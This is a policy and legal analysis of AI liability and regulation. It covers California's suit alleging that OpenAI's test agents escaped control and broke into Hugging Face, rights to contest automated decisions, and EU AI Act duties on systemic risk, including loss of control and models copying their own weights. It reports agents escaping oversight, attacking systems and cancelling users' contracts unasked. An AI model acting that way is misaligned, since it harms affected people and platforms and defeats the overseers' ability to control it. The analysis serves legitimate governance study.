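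An injunction against an AI company is more realistic when the danger is specific. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman identified as Doe, who says ChatGPT worsened a stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. Police had arrested the man, but he was about to be released. Her requests included an order to stop OpenAI from providing therapy through ChatGPT. Unlike potential victims of a future catastrophe, she could name the user she feared, describe what he had already done, and say when the danger would return.

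### California's suit against OpenAI

A public authority can sue without being a victim. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The plaintiff in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is "the People of the State of California", so nobody had to find an individual whom the agents had harmed or persuade that person to sue.

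Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, knowing they were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under control. He says the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's response that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

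One of Bonta's two legal claims rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares, and it is more relevant to harms that have no individual claimant. Bonta argues that governments, businesses and members of the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. They bear it even if no agent ever attacks them.

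Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court largely upheld an order that made former suppliers of lead paint pay to deal with it in older homes, which protected children the paint had not yet poisoned. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply the state's nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioid painkillers. OpenAI will probably argue that testing software is even less like a traditional nuisance, such as a polluted river or a blocked road.

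The financial penalties would be a weak deterrent if the court counted violations narrowly. Bonta asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting each misled customer as a violation would make the total far larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Neither remedy would make OpenAI pay for harm that might have happened, as Weil's punitive damages would.

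The orders Bonta wants could matter more. The court could require OpenAI to stop the practices he calls unlawful and remove the danger to the public, for instance by isolating its tests from the internet and monitoring its agents properly. OpenAI says it is already creating more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, and it may argue that this makes an order unnecessary. But a company can drop a voluntary safeguard when it becomes inconvenient, while it would need the court's permission to depart from an order.

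Bonta may also find it easier than a private claimant to get an order before trial. The California Supreme Court's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) applies when a public authority seeks an injunction under a law that expressly provides for one. If the authority shows it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant shows the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

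Other states are trying the same approach. In a June 2026 complaint, the Florida Attorney General asks a court to end what the state calls a public nuisance created by ChatGPT and to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Shavell's analysis offers some support for suing people as well as companies, because someone who controls a company's decisions and could lose their own money has a further reason to avoid risking harm that the company could not pay for.

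California's suit can help prevent the next escape from an OpenAI test, but it cannot undo the break-in at Hugging Face, where the platform says the agents accessed five customer datasets. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and he could do so because Hugging Face and the public survived it. His complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. If that happened first at another company, an order against OpenAI would not have prevented it.

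## What individual challenges can still reveal

A review that comes too late to help one person can still help others if it exposes a fault in the system that made the decision. The drivers' complaint about Uber, for example, led to a fine for the whole practice. Legal scholars who defend individual rights base their argument partly on this effect and partly on what an organisation owes the person it has judged.

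### The right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argued that the United States should let people challenge significant decisions made by AI, including decisions by private companies. American proposals at the time relied mainly on duties that apply to a system as a whole, such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban wanted the right to contest decisions "in addition" to such duties.

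They model it on due process, the American constitutional principle that the government must give people notice and a hearing before it takes away something important, such as a welfare benefit. They see the ability to challenge a significant decision as a core principle of the rule of law. An audit cannot replace that ability, since a lender's software might pass every test for bias and still refuse one woman a loan because of somebody else's debts.

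*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains Kaminski and Urban's four forms of contestation, which result from two choices by lawmakers. Lawmakers can write a "contestation rule", which settles details such as deadlines and the form of a complaint in advance, or a "contestation standard", which establishes the right but leaves the procedure to others. They also choose whether to make the right "substantive", by specifying grounds for a challenge, or "procedural", by providing a process without tying it to particular grounds.

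Article 22(3) of the GDPR is close to a procedural standard, because it lets people contest a decision but doesn't specify what counts as a good objection. The Fair Credit Billing Act, an American law that Kaminski and Urban use as a case study, is more specific. It lists the billing errors that a credit card holder can dispute and sets deadlines for both sides. That works because wrong charges are easy to recognize. Lawmakers would struggle to write a similar list for a general-purpose model, which may both rank job applicants and cancel insurance policies. A standard can cover both uses, but it leaves companies to decide how seriously to take a complaint.

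Kaminski and Urban concede that AI decisions can be hard to understand and therefore to contest, and that automation bias may prejudice people against anyone who challenges a machine. It is also unclear how much challenges would reduce the savings from automation. The right to contest achieves nothing if organisations give people poor notice and little information.

### Individual rights and cooperation with companies

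In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) identifies three kinds of concern behind calls to regulate automated decisions. Instrumental concerns are about consequences such as error and bias, while dignitary concerns are about treating people as objects or restricting their freedom to choose. Justificatory concerns are about whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate. For example, a police officer can excuse a driver who is speeding to the hospital, but an automated system may not take the hospital into account.

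Audits and technical standards can reduce errors, but Kaminski argues that only individual rights fully address the other two concerns. She therefore proposes combining these rights with "collaborative governance", in which regulators and companies work out together how to control a system. Regulators need companies' help because companies know their own systems best, but companies could use the arrangement to write lenient rules for themselves.

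The GDPR provides little protection against this. Companies must assess the impact of risky processing, but they mostly do so internally or in discussion with regulators. Kaminski suggests in *Binary Governance* that individual rights may have to fill the gap. Each person who demands an explanation gets a small piece of information about the system, and journalists and campaign groups can put the pieces together. She expects this to be slow and expensive. If it works, outsiders can check whether cooperation between companies and regulators serves the public, which gives people a reason to accept the results.

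The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale are more sceptical. In 2017 they warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation gives people a false sense of control over complex systems. They had more confidence in the GDPR's other tools, such as impact assessments and certification. Reviewing their article for Jotwell, an online law journal, Kaminski replied that companies might capture this system without some public oversight.

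Her reply is convincing for credit scoring, where thousands of refused applicants could each learn something about how the system works. It is harder to apply to frontier models. Outside scrutiny of these models would be especially valuable, because regulators depend even more on the companies that build them. But an applicant who learns how an employer used a score learns very little about the model that produced it.

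### From a complaint to a correction

One successful complaint can matter more when software makes the decisions. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) explains that American administrative law separates making a rule for everyone from applying it to one person, whereas automated systems combine the two. A caseworker who misunderstands a benefits rule gets her own cases wrong, but if a programmer misunderstands it, the software may get every case wrong. A claimant who proves the programmer's mistake can therefore reveal an error in thousands of files. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats challenges to single decisions as a way to discover systemic errors.

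Before a whole system is corrected, someone has to notice that a decision was wrong, obtain evidence and complain. Someone else then has to see that the complaint resembles others, and a company, regulator or court has to order a change.

A pattern across individual complaints can easily go unnoticed. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines how complaints about one city's automated system might fail to improve it. The city sends each complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case, and according to the system's documentation, nobody tracks error metrics. Staff may therefore settle complaints one at a time without asking the developers to correct the underlying fault. The study infers this risk from documents and interviews, and does not show that any particular fault went uncorrected.

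Individual challenges are less likely to reveal a pattern of errors when many organisations use the same general-purpose model. Suppose 400 employers use software built on a model that marks applicants down for years spent caring for children, and the software wrongly rejects 2,000 people in a year. If a tenth of them suspect a mistake and a tenth of those ask for a review, the employers will receive 20 requests between them. Most will receive none, and hardly any will receive two. Each employer that gets a request may correct the decision properly and still see no pattern. If employers had to forward the requests to the model's provider, the provider would receive all 20 complaints about career gaps.

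*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends periodic reviews of issues that recur in appeals, and public statements on how appeals have changed the rules. It also recommends guaranteeing reviewers access to material about the model or system when they need it to understand a decision. For a general-purpose model, the provider would have to supply some of that material, even though the employer handles the appeal.

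*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that people may want to contest a system's goal or data sources as well as its output. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes four levels of challenge for AI in public spaces. Residents could ask for corrections to public information about a system, contest a particular output, object to a use outside the system's agreed purpose, or trigger an audit that might end in the system's removal.

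This escalation makes sense for a city, which can remove a system it has commissioned. An employer can also stop using a model, but other employers will keep using it. A data protection authority that spotted the problem with career gaps could order each employer to stop relying on the scores, because the employers are the controllers. It would need another legal basis to make the provider correct the model for everyone. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that successful AI policy depends partly on class actions. A representative action could combine the applicants' claims, but they would still need a claim against the right company.

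Appeals can also make a system less accurate. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical case in which the people who appeal against low grades are mostly wealthy parents whose children deserved the low grades. Suppose an algorithm gives 100 students grades that are too low. Ten of them appeal and win, but so do 20 students whose low grades were right. The number of wrong grades then rises from 100 to 110. The article concludes that a review should examine the performance of the whole tool as well as single cases. This risk is a good reason to test the tool more widely when people complain, but not to refuse to hear their complaints.

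### Evidence beyond an explanation

People who complain often lack the evidence to show that a decision was wrong. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Of the 109 resolved cases in which claimants had at least some access to evidence about the system, 101 (93%) ended in their favour, compared with only one of the 11 without such access. Explanations seemed to make no difference, as the four claimants who received detailed explanations but no access to evidence all lost.

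These figures do not show that access causes success. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers turn away cases they cannot prove, and that a strong case may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. One person did all the coding. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, but claimants who can do that already have a better case, which makes the effect of access harder to isolate. Six claims against online platforms failed despite full access, because American law shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

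Stewart found that evidence helped claimants check that the organisation had used the right data, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test whether different data would have changed the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU suggested something similar to this last test, but the company would choose which changes to report, whereas Stewart would let the affected person choose. In his example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 in a hiring system with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

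Stewart suggests allowing each person about 50 such tests, to prevent people from mapping the whole system. For a program that always gives the same answer to the same input, 50 is plenty. But suppose the bookkeeper is testing a general-purpose model whose scores for the same application vary with a standard deviation of eight points. If she submits her application 25 times with the career gap and 25 times without it, the two averages will differ by more than about 4.4 points by chance alone only one time in 20. A ten-point penalty for the gap would show up clearly, but she would have no tests left to check the effect of her age or her name.

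The tests must also use the version of the model that made the decision, as Stewart recognises. An employer can store its own scoring program for years, but not a model that runs only on the provider's servers, and the provider may have replaced that version by the time the bookkeeper complains.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade an organisation to reverse a decision. Common explanation methods show how a model's result changes when its input changes slightly. They might reveal, for instance, that asking for a larger loan would improve a rejected applicant's chances. This apparent mistake shows only that the model goes wrong somewhere near her case. Most models go wrong somewhere, so her own refusal may still be correct.

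Three kinds of evidence give a person better grounds to challenge a decision. The organisation may have used wrong data, and correcting it would change the result. It may have left out something important, as when a student accused of cheating produces her earlier drafts. Or other models that are just as good may give different results for the same person.

Suppose a lender could have chosen any of 100 equally good models, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. Whichever decision her data supports, at least 30 of the models get her case wrong, so a lender that picks one at random has at least a 30% chance of picking one that does. In general, the chance is at least the share of models in the smaller group. This disagreement does not prove that her refusal was a mistake, but it gives the lender a good reason to look at her application again.

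An employer cannot train 100 frontier models to find out how often they disagree about the bookkeeper. It could send her application to models from several companies, though these would not be equivalent in the sense the argument requires. If the models disagreed, she would have a reason to ask for a closer look. If they all rejected her, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

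Freiesleben and his co-authors argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to these kinds of evidence, since it lets them state their view and requires meaningful information about the decision, though the CJEU has not gone that far. They accept that the evidence could be costly to provide and might expose trade secrets, but reply that an organisation that cannot support a proper challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

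### How organisations respond

Even a well-supported complaint may not change anything. Pi and colleagues found their 43 disputes by searching a public database of AI incidents, earlier research and news reports. They started with 87 candidates and added cases to the study until further cases revealed nothing new. One researcher classified all the cases, and two others each checked half. The team chose the cases for variety, and all had attracted public attention, so they show how disputes can unfold but not how often people win.

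Besides denying responsibility, organisations denied or played down the harm, tried to restrict who could challenge them and where, defended the algorithm as the best choice, withheld information, or made small concessions late. When a user reported harmful advice from a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an executive at the association accused her of making it up. The association acknowledged the problem only after others had confirmed it, and then shut the chatbot down.

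That dispute ended within a year, as did the one over the algorithm that set British students' A-level grades in 2020. In both cases the harm was immediate, responsibility was clear, and an easy alternative existed. *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about how Idaho calculated budgets for people receiving Medicaid (public health insurance), has taken much longer. The state claimed that its formula was a trade secret, so the claimants argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest cuts to their support. In 2017 they won a commitment to replace the system, but by 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began, the state had not fully carried it out.

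Remedies for individuals and corrections to the system do not always happen together. Arkansas repaid some people after an algorithm cut their home care hours, but resisted an audit of the algorithm. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, restricted minors' access to its chats after media and regulatory pressure, before any of the families suing it had obtained a result. The Character.AI case supports Kaminski's view that individual stories can influence how companies behave, although publicity seems to have mattered more than any formal right to a review.

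Disputes about future harm achieved much less. Pi and colleagues' examples include the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter got a great deal of attention, but the harm had not happened, people disagreed about who would cause it, and the demand threatened the industry's commercial plans. They suggest that in such cases campaigners may do better to gather evidence and seek procedural safeguards before demanding that a company withdraw a system.

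### Early warnings from complaints

Complaints are most useful as a warning when a fault affects many people in a similar way and some of them notice. Discrimination often meets these conditions once somebody compares the cases. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose hiring software had filtered out older applicants. Stewart notes that the pattern became visible only when the commission could look at results across many applicants.

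Recurring false statements are even easier to find. The accountant falsely accused of fraud in a chatbot's answer can ask the same question again from another account without a court order, and so can a journalist or a regulator. In this respect, outsiders can check a public chatbot more easily than a bank's private scoring program. If hundreds of people find invented convictions under their own names, the provider has good evidence of a general fault, even if no single statement counts as a decision under Article 22.

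Complaints are a poor guide to dangerous misuse. Someone who gets a model to help him plan an attack will not complain about the answer. He might complain if the model refuses, and so might a chemist with an innocent question. A provider that adjusted its safeguards in response to complaints would hear mostly about refusals and could make the model less safe.

Individual challenges also come too late to prevent a disaster without smaller precedents. If agents carry out a billion tasks a week and one task in ten billion goes catastrophically wrong, the first catastrophe will come after about ten weeks on average, and until then there is nothing to complain about. There may be earlier signs if the same tendency also causes minor harm. Complaints from a thousand users whose agents cancelled contracts without asking would give a provider reason to wonder what its agents might do with more important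 systems. Without such complaints, the first signs might appear in the provider's own tests, where no outsider is present to complain, and the public would learn of them only if the provider reported them.

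## Duties on model providers before harm occurs

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for dangerous behaviour and report the results to a regulator. These duties depend on what the model can do, and they apply whether or not it is used to make a decision about anyone. A provider that skips the tests breaks the law even if its model never harms anyone and nobody discovers a loss or complains.

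### Which models the duties cover

The Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55.

*Article 55*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, includes the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because these effects can be reasonably foreseeable rather than actual, the definition can cover a disaster that has not yet happened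 and has no identifiable victims.

Under Article 51, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a model enters this class if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because testing takes time and experts disagree about the results, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations.

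A common rule of thumb estimates this figure by multiplying the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. Suppose a provider trains a model with 300 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵

The presumption applies to this model. If the model had a third as many weights, training it would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the presumption would not apply, though the Commission could still classify the model on other evidence.

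The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold for presumed systemic risk, or of learning that it will. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk.

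If the classification stands, Article 55 imposes four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which people try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

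### One model under the Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves providers to work out what an adequate assessment involves. The Commission addresses this through the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted as independent experts. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

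The provider of the 300-billion-weight model must first write a framework that explains how it will assess risks, which risks it will accept and who in the company is responsible. It must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy.

The provider then identifies systemic risks. The Code requires every signatory to analyse four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider must also look for others. For each risk, it develops scenarios, such as the criminal attack on hospital computers described earlier.

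To analyse the hospital scenario, the provider gathers outside evidence, for example from incident databases and interviews with security experts. It tests whether the model can carry out such an attack and then estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code, shows that this estimate can be a label such as "moderate" instead of a number.

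The provider must also define measurable "tiers" of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and say which safeguards each tier requires. Suppose its top tier for cyberattacks begins when a model can break into a simulated hospital network, without human help, in 25% of attempts. If the provider's model succeeds in three of 20 attempts, or 15%, it has not reached that tier.

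Twenty attempts are too few to confirm this apparent pass, since a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 38%. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for this sort of uncertainty, as well as for tests that miss some of what a model can do, later improvements to the model, and users who get round its safeguards. A careful provider would therefore treat the model as having reached the top tier.

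Under the Code, the provider may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Here it postpones the release, trains the model to refuse requests for attack code, adds a filter that blocks such code, and plans to let only vetted customers use the model at first. It must then repeat the assessment. This time, testers get an attack past the safeguards once in 200 attempts, and the provider concludes that it can release the model.

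The provider must also protect the model's weights from theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards. The Code waives this duty if anyone can already download a more capable model, because stealing the weights would then add little to what a criminal could already do.

By the day of release, the provider must give the AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The provider does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, so the model may be on sale before an official has read the full report.

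After release, the provider must monitor how people use the model. If the model is among the provider's most capable, the provider must usually update the report at least every six months. It must also give independent evaluators free access, including to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

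### Providers that judge their own models

In this example, the provider set the 25% tier, designed the tests, interpreted the results and decided that one successful attack in 200 was acceptable. It also earns money only if it releases the model. If it had set the top tier at 50%, the same three successes in 20 would have caused no delay.

It makes sense to give providers so much of the work because, as Shavell pointed out about companies in general, they usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does. Nobody outside the company could design good tests for an unreleased model without its help. The Code also tries to give risk monitoring some independence within the company. A provider can satisfy the Code's rules on responsibility partly by appointing a senior manager to monitor systemic risk who does not also run research or product development. But that manager still works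 for the company, and other executives may overrule her.

Outside evaluators are a better check because they have less to gain from the release. Under the Code, a provider should generally involve them or explain in its report why an exception applies. But they only advise the provider, which still decides whether to release the model. A recruiter who reviews an automated rejection also works for the organisation that made it, but the job applicant can at least state her case. Nobody who might be harmed by an attack on a hospital takes part in the decision to release the model, although the Code lists public consultations among the ways to gather evidence.

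### Fundamental rights in the Code

The Code covers discrimination by general-purpose models less thoroughly than cyberattacks. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the Code lists risks to these rights among the types that providers must consider. But they are not among the four risks that every signatory must analyse.

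A provider must therefore set measurable tiers for cyberattacks. For discrimination, it first decides whether its model poses a systemic risk at all. If so, it may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which follows the Code's approach, describes the four named risks as its "primary" categories and leaves any others to be identified for each model.

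In the earlier example, a model marks applicants down for years spent caring for children. Its provider could argue that much weaker models have the same bias, so the risk is not "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced ones. This is a strong argument based on the wording of the definition. The model's wide reach makes the harm worse, but does not by itself make the risk specific to those capabilities.

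The European Commission seems to take a broader view. Its announcement of the start of enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four named risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the Code as expecting providers to look for risks to fundamental rights. Since following the Code does not prove compliance, the Commission could still find that a provider breached Article 55 by ignoring discrimination. Until it brings such a case, a provider has much clearer reasons to test for cyberattacks than for unfair treatment of carers.

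### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines for the first report, counted from the day the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company | 5 days |
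| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider must then investigate the cause and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Whether these duties apply depends on the meaning of "serious incident". The Act's definition, in Article 3(49), concerns AI systems and covers events that lead to actual harm, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights law. If a model tries to copy its weights to an outside server and a firewall stops it, the provider may have nothing to report, although this is the sort of warning a regulator would most want. The Code treats near misses as a reason to update the report on the model, but only if the provider judges that they seriously undermine its case that the risks are acceptable.

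The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was easily serious enough to be a cybersecurity breach. The Act may not cover every model a company uses in an internal test, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. But Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development, and the Code applies throughout a model's life. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

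A reporting deadline that starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident also does little to speed up a company that is not monitoring for incidents. If an agent breaks into a server on 1 July and its provider notices on 20 July, a report on 25 July is on time.

The last row of the table raises a different difficulty. If the bookkeeper's rejection was illegal discrimination, it breached EU law protecting fundamental rights, and the model helped to cause that breach. Read literally, the Code would require the provider to report the breach within 15 days of learning of it. A provider with hundreds of millions of users might then have to send the AI Office thousands of reports a year, mostly about its customers' decisions. A narrower reading would keep the number manageable but exclude the cases in which individuals most often suffer harm. In practice, the provider will seldom have to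 choose between these readings, because nobody is likely to tell it about cases like the bookkeeper's.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Providers have had duties under these articles since August 2025. However, the Commission could not investigate or punish breaches until 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It can now demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, and require a provider to correct a breach or take its model off the market under Article 93. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

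The power to evaluate a model matters most, because it lets officials check a provider's conclusions without relying on the provider's report. On 20 July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations, which the law firm Sorainen summarises. The rules cover access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Officials could use this access to run their own version of the hospital test.

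The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can do this before any disaster happens. In the earlier example, a provider refused to spend €500 million on a safety measure because the measure would reduce its own expected losses by only €100 million. If that provider has a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion, and the measure becomes worthwhile if the provider thinks skipping it carries at least a one in three chance of that fine. This assumes that the law clearly requires the measure, which may be hard to show when the provider has written its own criteria.

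So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says the AI Office had previously been very cooperative but now expects companies to have their documents ready.

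The AI Office may be too small to do much more. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, counted 38 officials in the new enforcement team. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit alone, and higher pay to attract people who might otherwise join an AI company or Britain's AI Security Institute. A small team can supervise a few companies, but it will probably have to accept most of what they report.

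### Capable models below the compute thresholds

California and New York set a higher threshold than the EU. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. They must publish a report on each such model by the time they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments in the release report. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, applies from January 2027 to large developers, defined by the same computation and revenue thresholds, and also requires them to publish and follow a safety framework. The EU's duties would apply to the 300-billion-weight model, trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, but neither state would count it as a frontier model.

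A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations might still be one of the best in the world. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models his company, Anthropic, released this year took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as adding that many used "considerably less". The post also reports a clarification that the figure includes training done after a model's initial training. As another forum user replied, Anthropic's very strongest models could still have used more, because Kaplan said only "most".

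Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained even one model using more than 10²⁶ operations, but the duty to publish a report before release does not cover its models below that threshold. Anthropic may voluntarily publish reports for those models, which a less careful company may not do.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still covers most of these models, but it may not for long. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a fifth each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below the EU's threshold as well.

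The same threshold can also cover too many models as companies buy more computing power. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The Code's drafters had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow their chapter. At the higher forecast, there would be about eight models for each of the present 38 officials. Raising the threshold would reduce their workload but exempt models that use computing power more efficiently.

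Computation is still a useful first measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators use it as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and that they add other measures over time. This seems right, and the AI Act is better suited to it than the American laws are, because the European Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities. Under *Article 51*, the Commission can also amend the threshold when technology changes, without a new law.

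A better measure is hard to find. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in method. But it does not cover the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to attack a hospital. For the EU's purposes, direct tests of dangerous capabilities would be more relevant than either number, though they come later and cost more.

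### Who can ask the regulator to act

The Act can be enforced without a claimant, but somebody still has to notice when a provider breaks it. The AI Office can investigate on its own initiative, and the Act gives several groups ways to alert it to a problem, though the one available to people affected by a model is the weakest.

Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* explains that Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, which polices AI products. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not entitle a person who complains to a new decision on their own case.

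The European Commission's online form for such complaints covers less than the article's wording suggests. According to the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the form covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and people should not use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The systems it covers are mainly those whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank. A ChatGPT user could therefore use the form to complain that ChatGPT manipulates people in a way the Act prohibits, but not that OpenAI failed to assess the risks of the model behind it.

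The bookkeeper's vendor built its recruitment software on another company's model, so her complaint would go to a national authority. Many countries have been slow to prepare for such complaints. Gao cites a European Parliament briefing that found only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

The vendor has a more direct route, because Article 89 lets "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, complain to the Commission about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to explain why they qualify and to supply enough information for officials to assess the alleged breach. A vendor that notices lower scores for carers could test the model thoroughly and submit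 the results. But it cannot complain anonymously, and it may not want to accuse a supplier its whole product depends on. It could instead tell the model to ignore career gaps and not file a complaint.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) specifies that an alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, which means at least 31 of the 60. The AI Office may then use its powers but does not have to.

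This is the most promising way to deal with capable models that fall below the compute threshold, because the panel can point to what a model does, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But the panel needs evidence, and a provider has little reason to volunteer any about a model it considers exempt.

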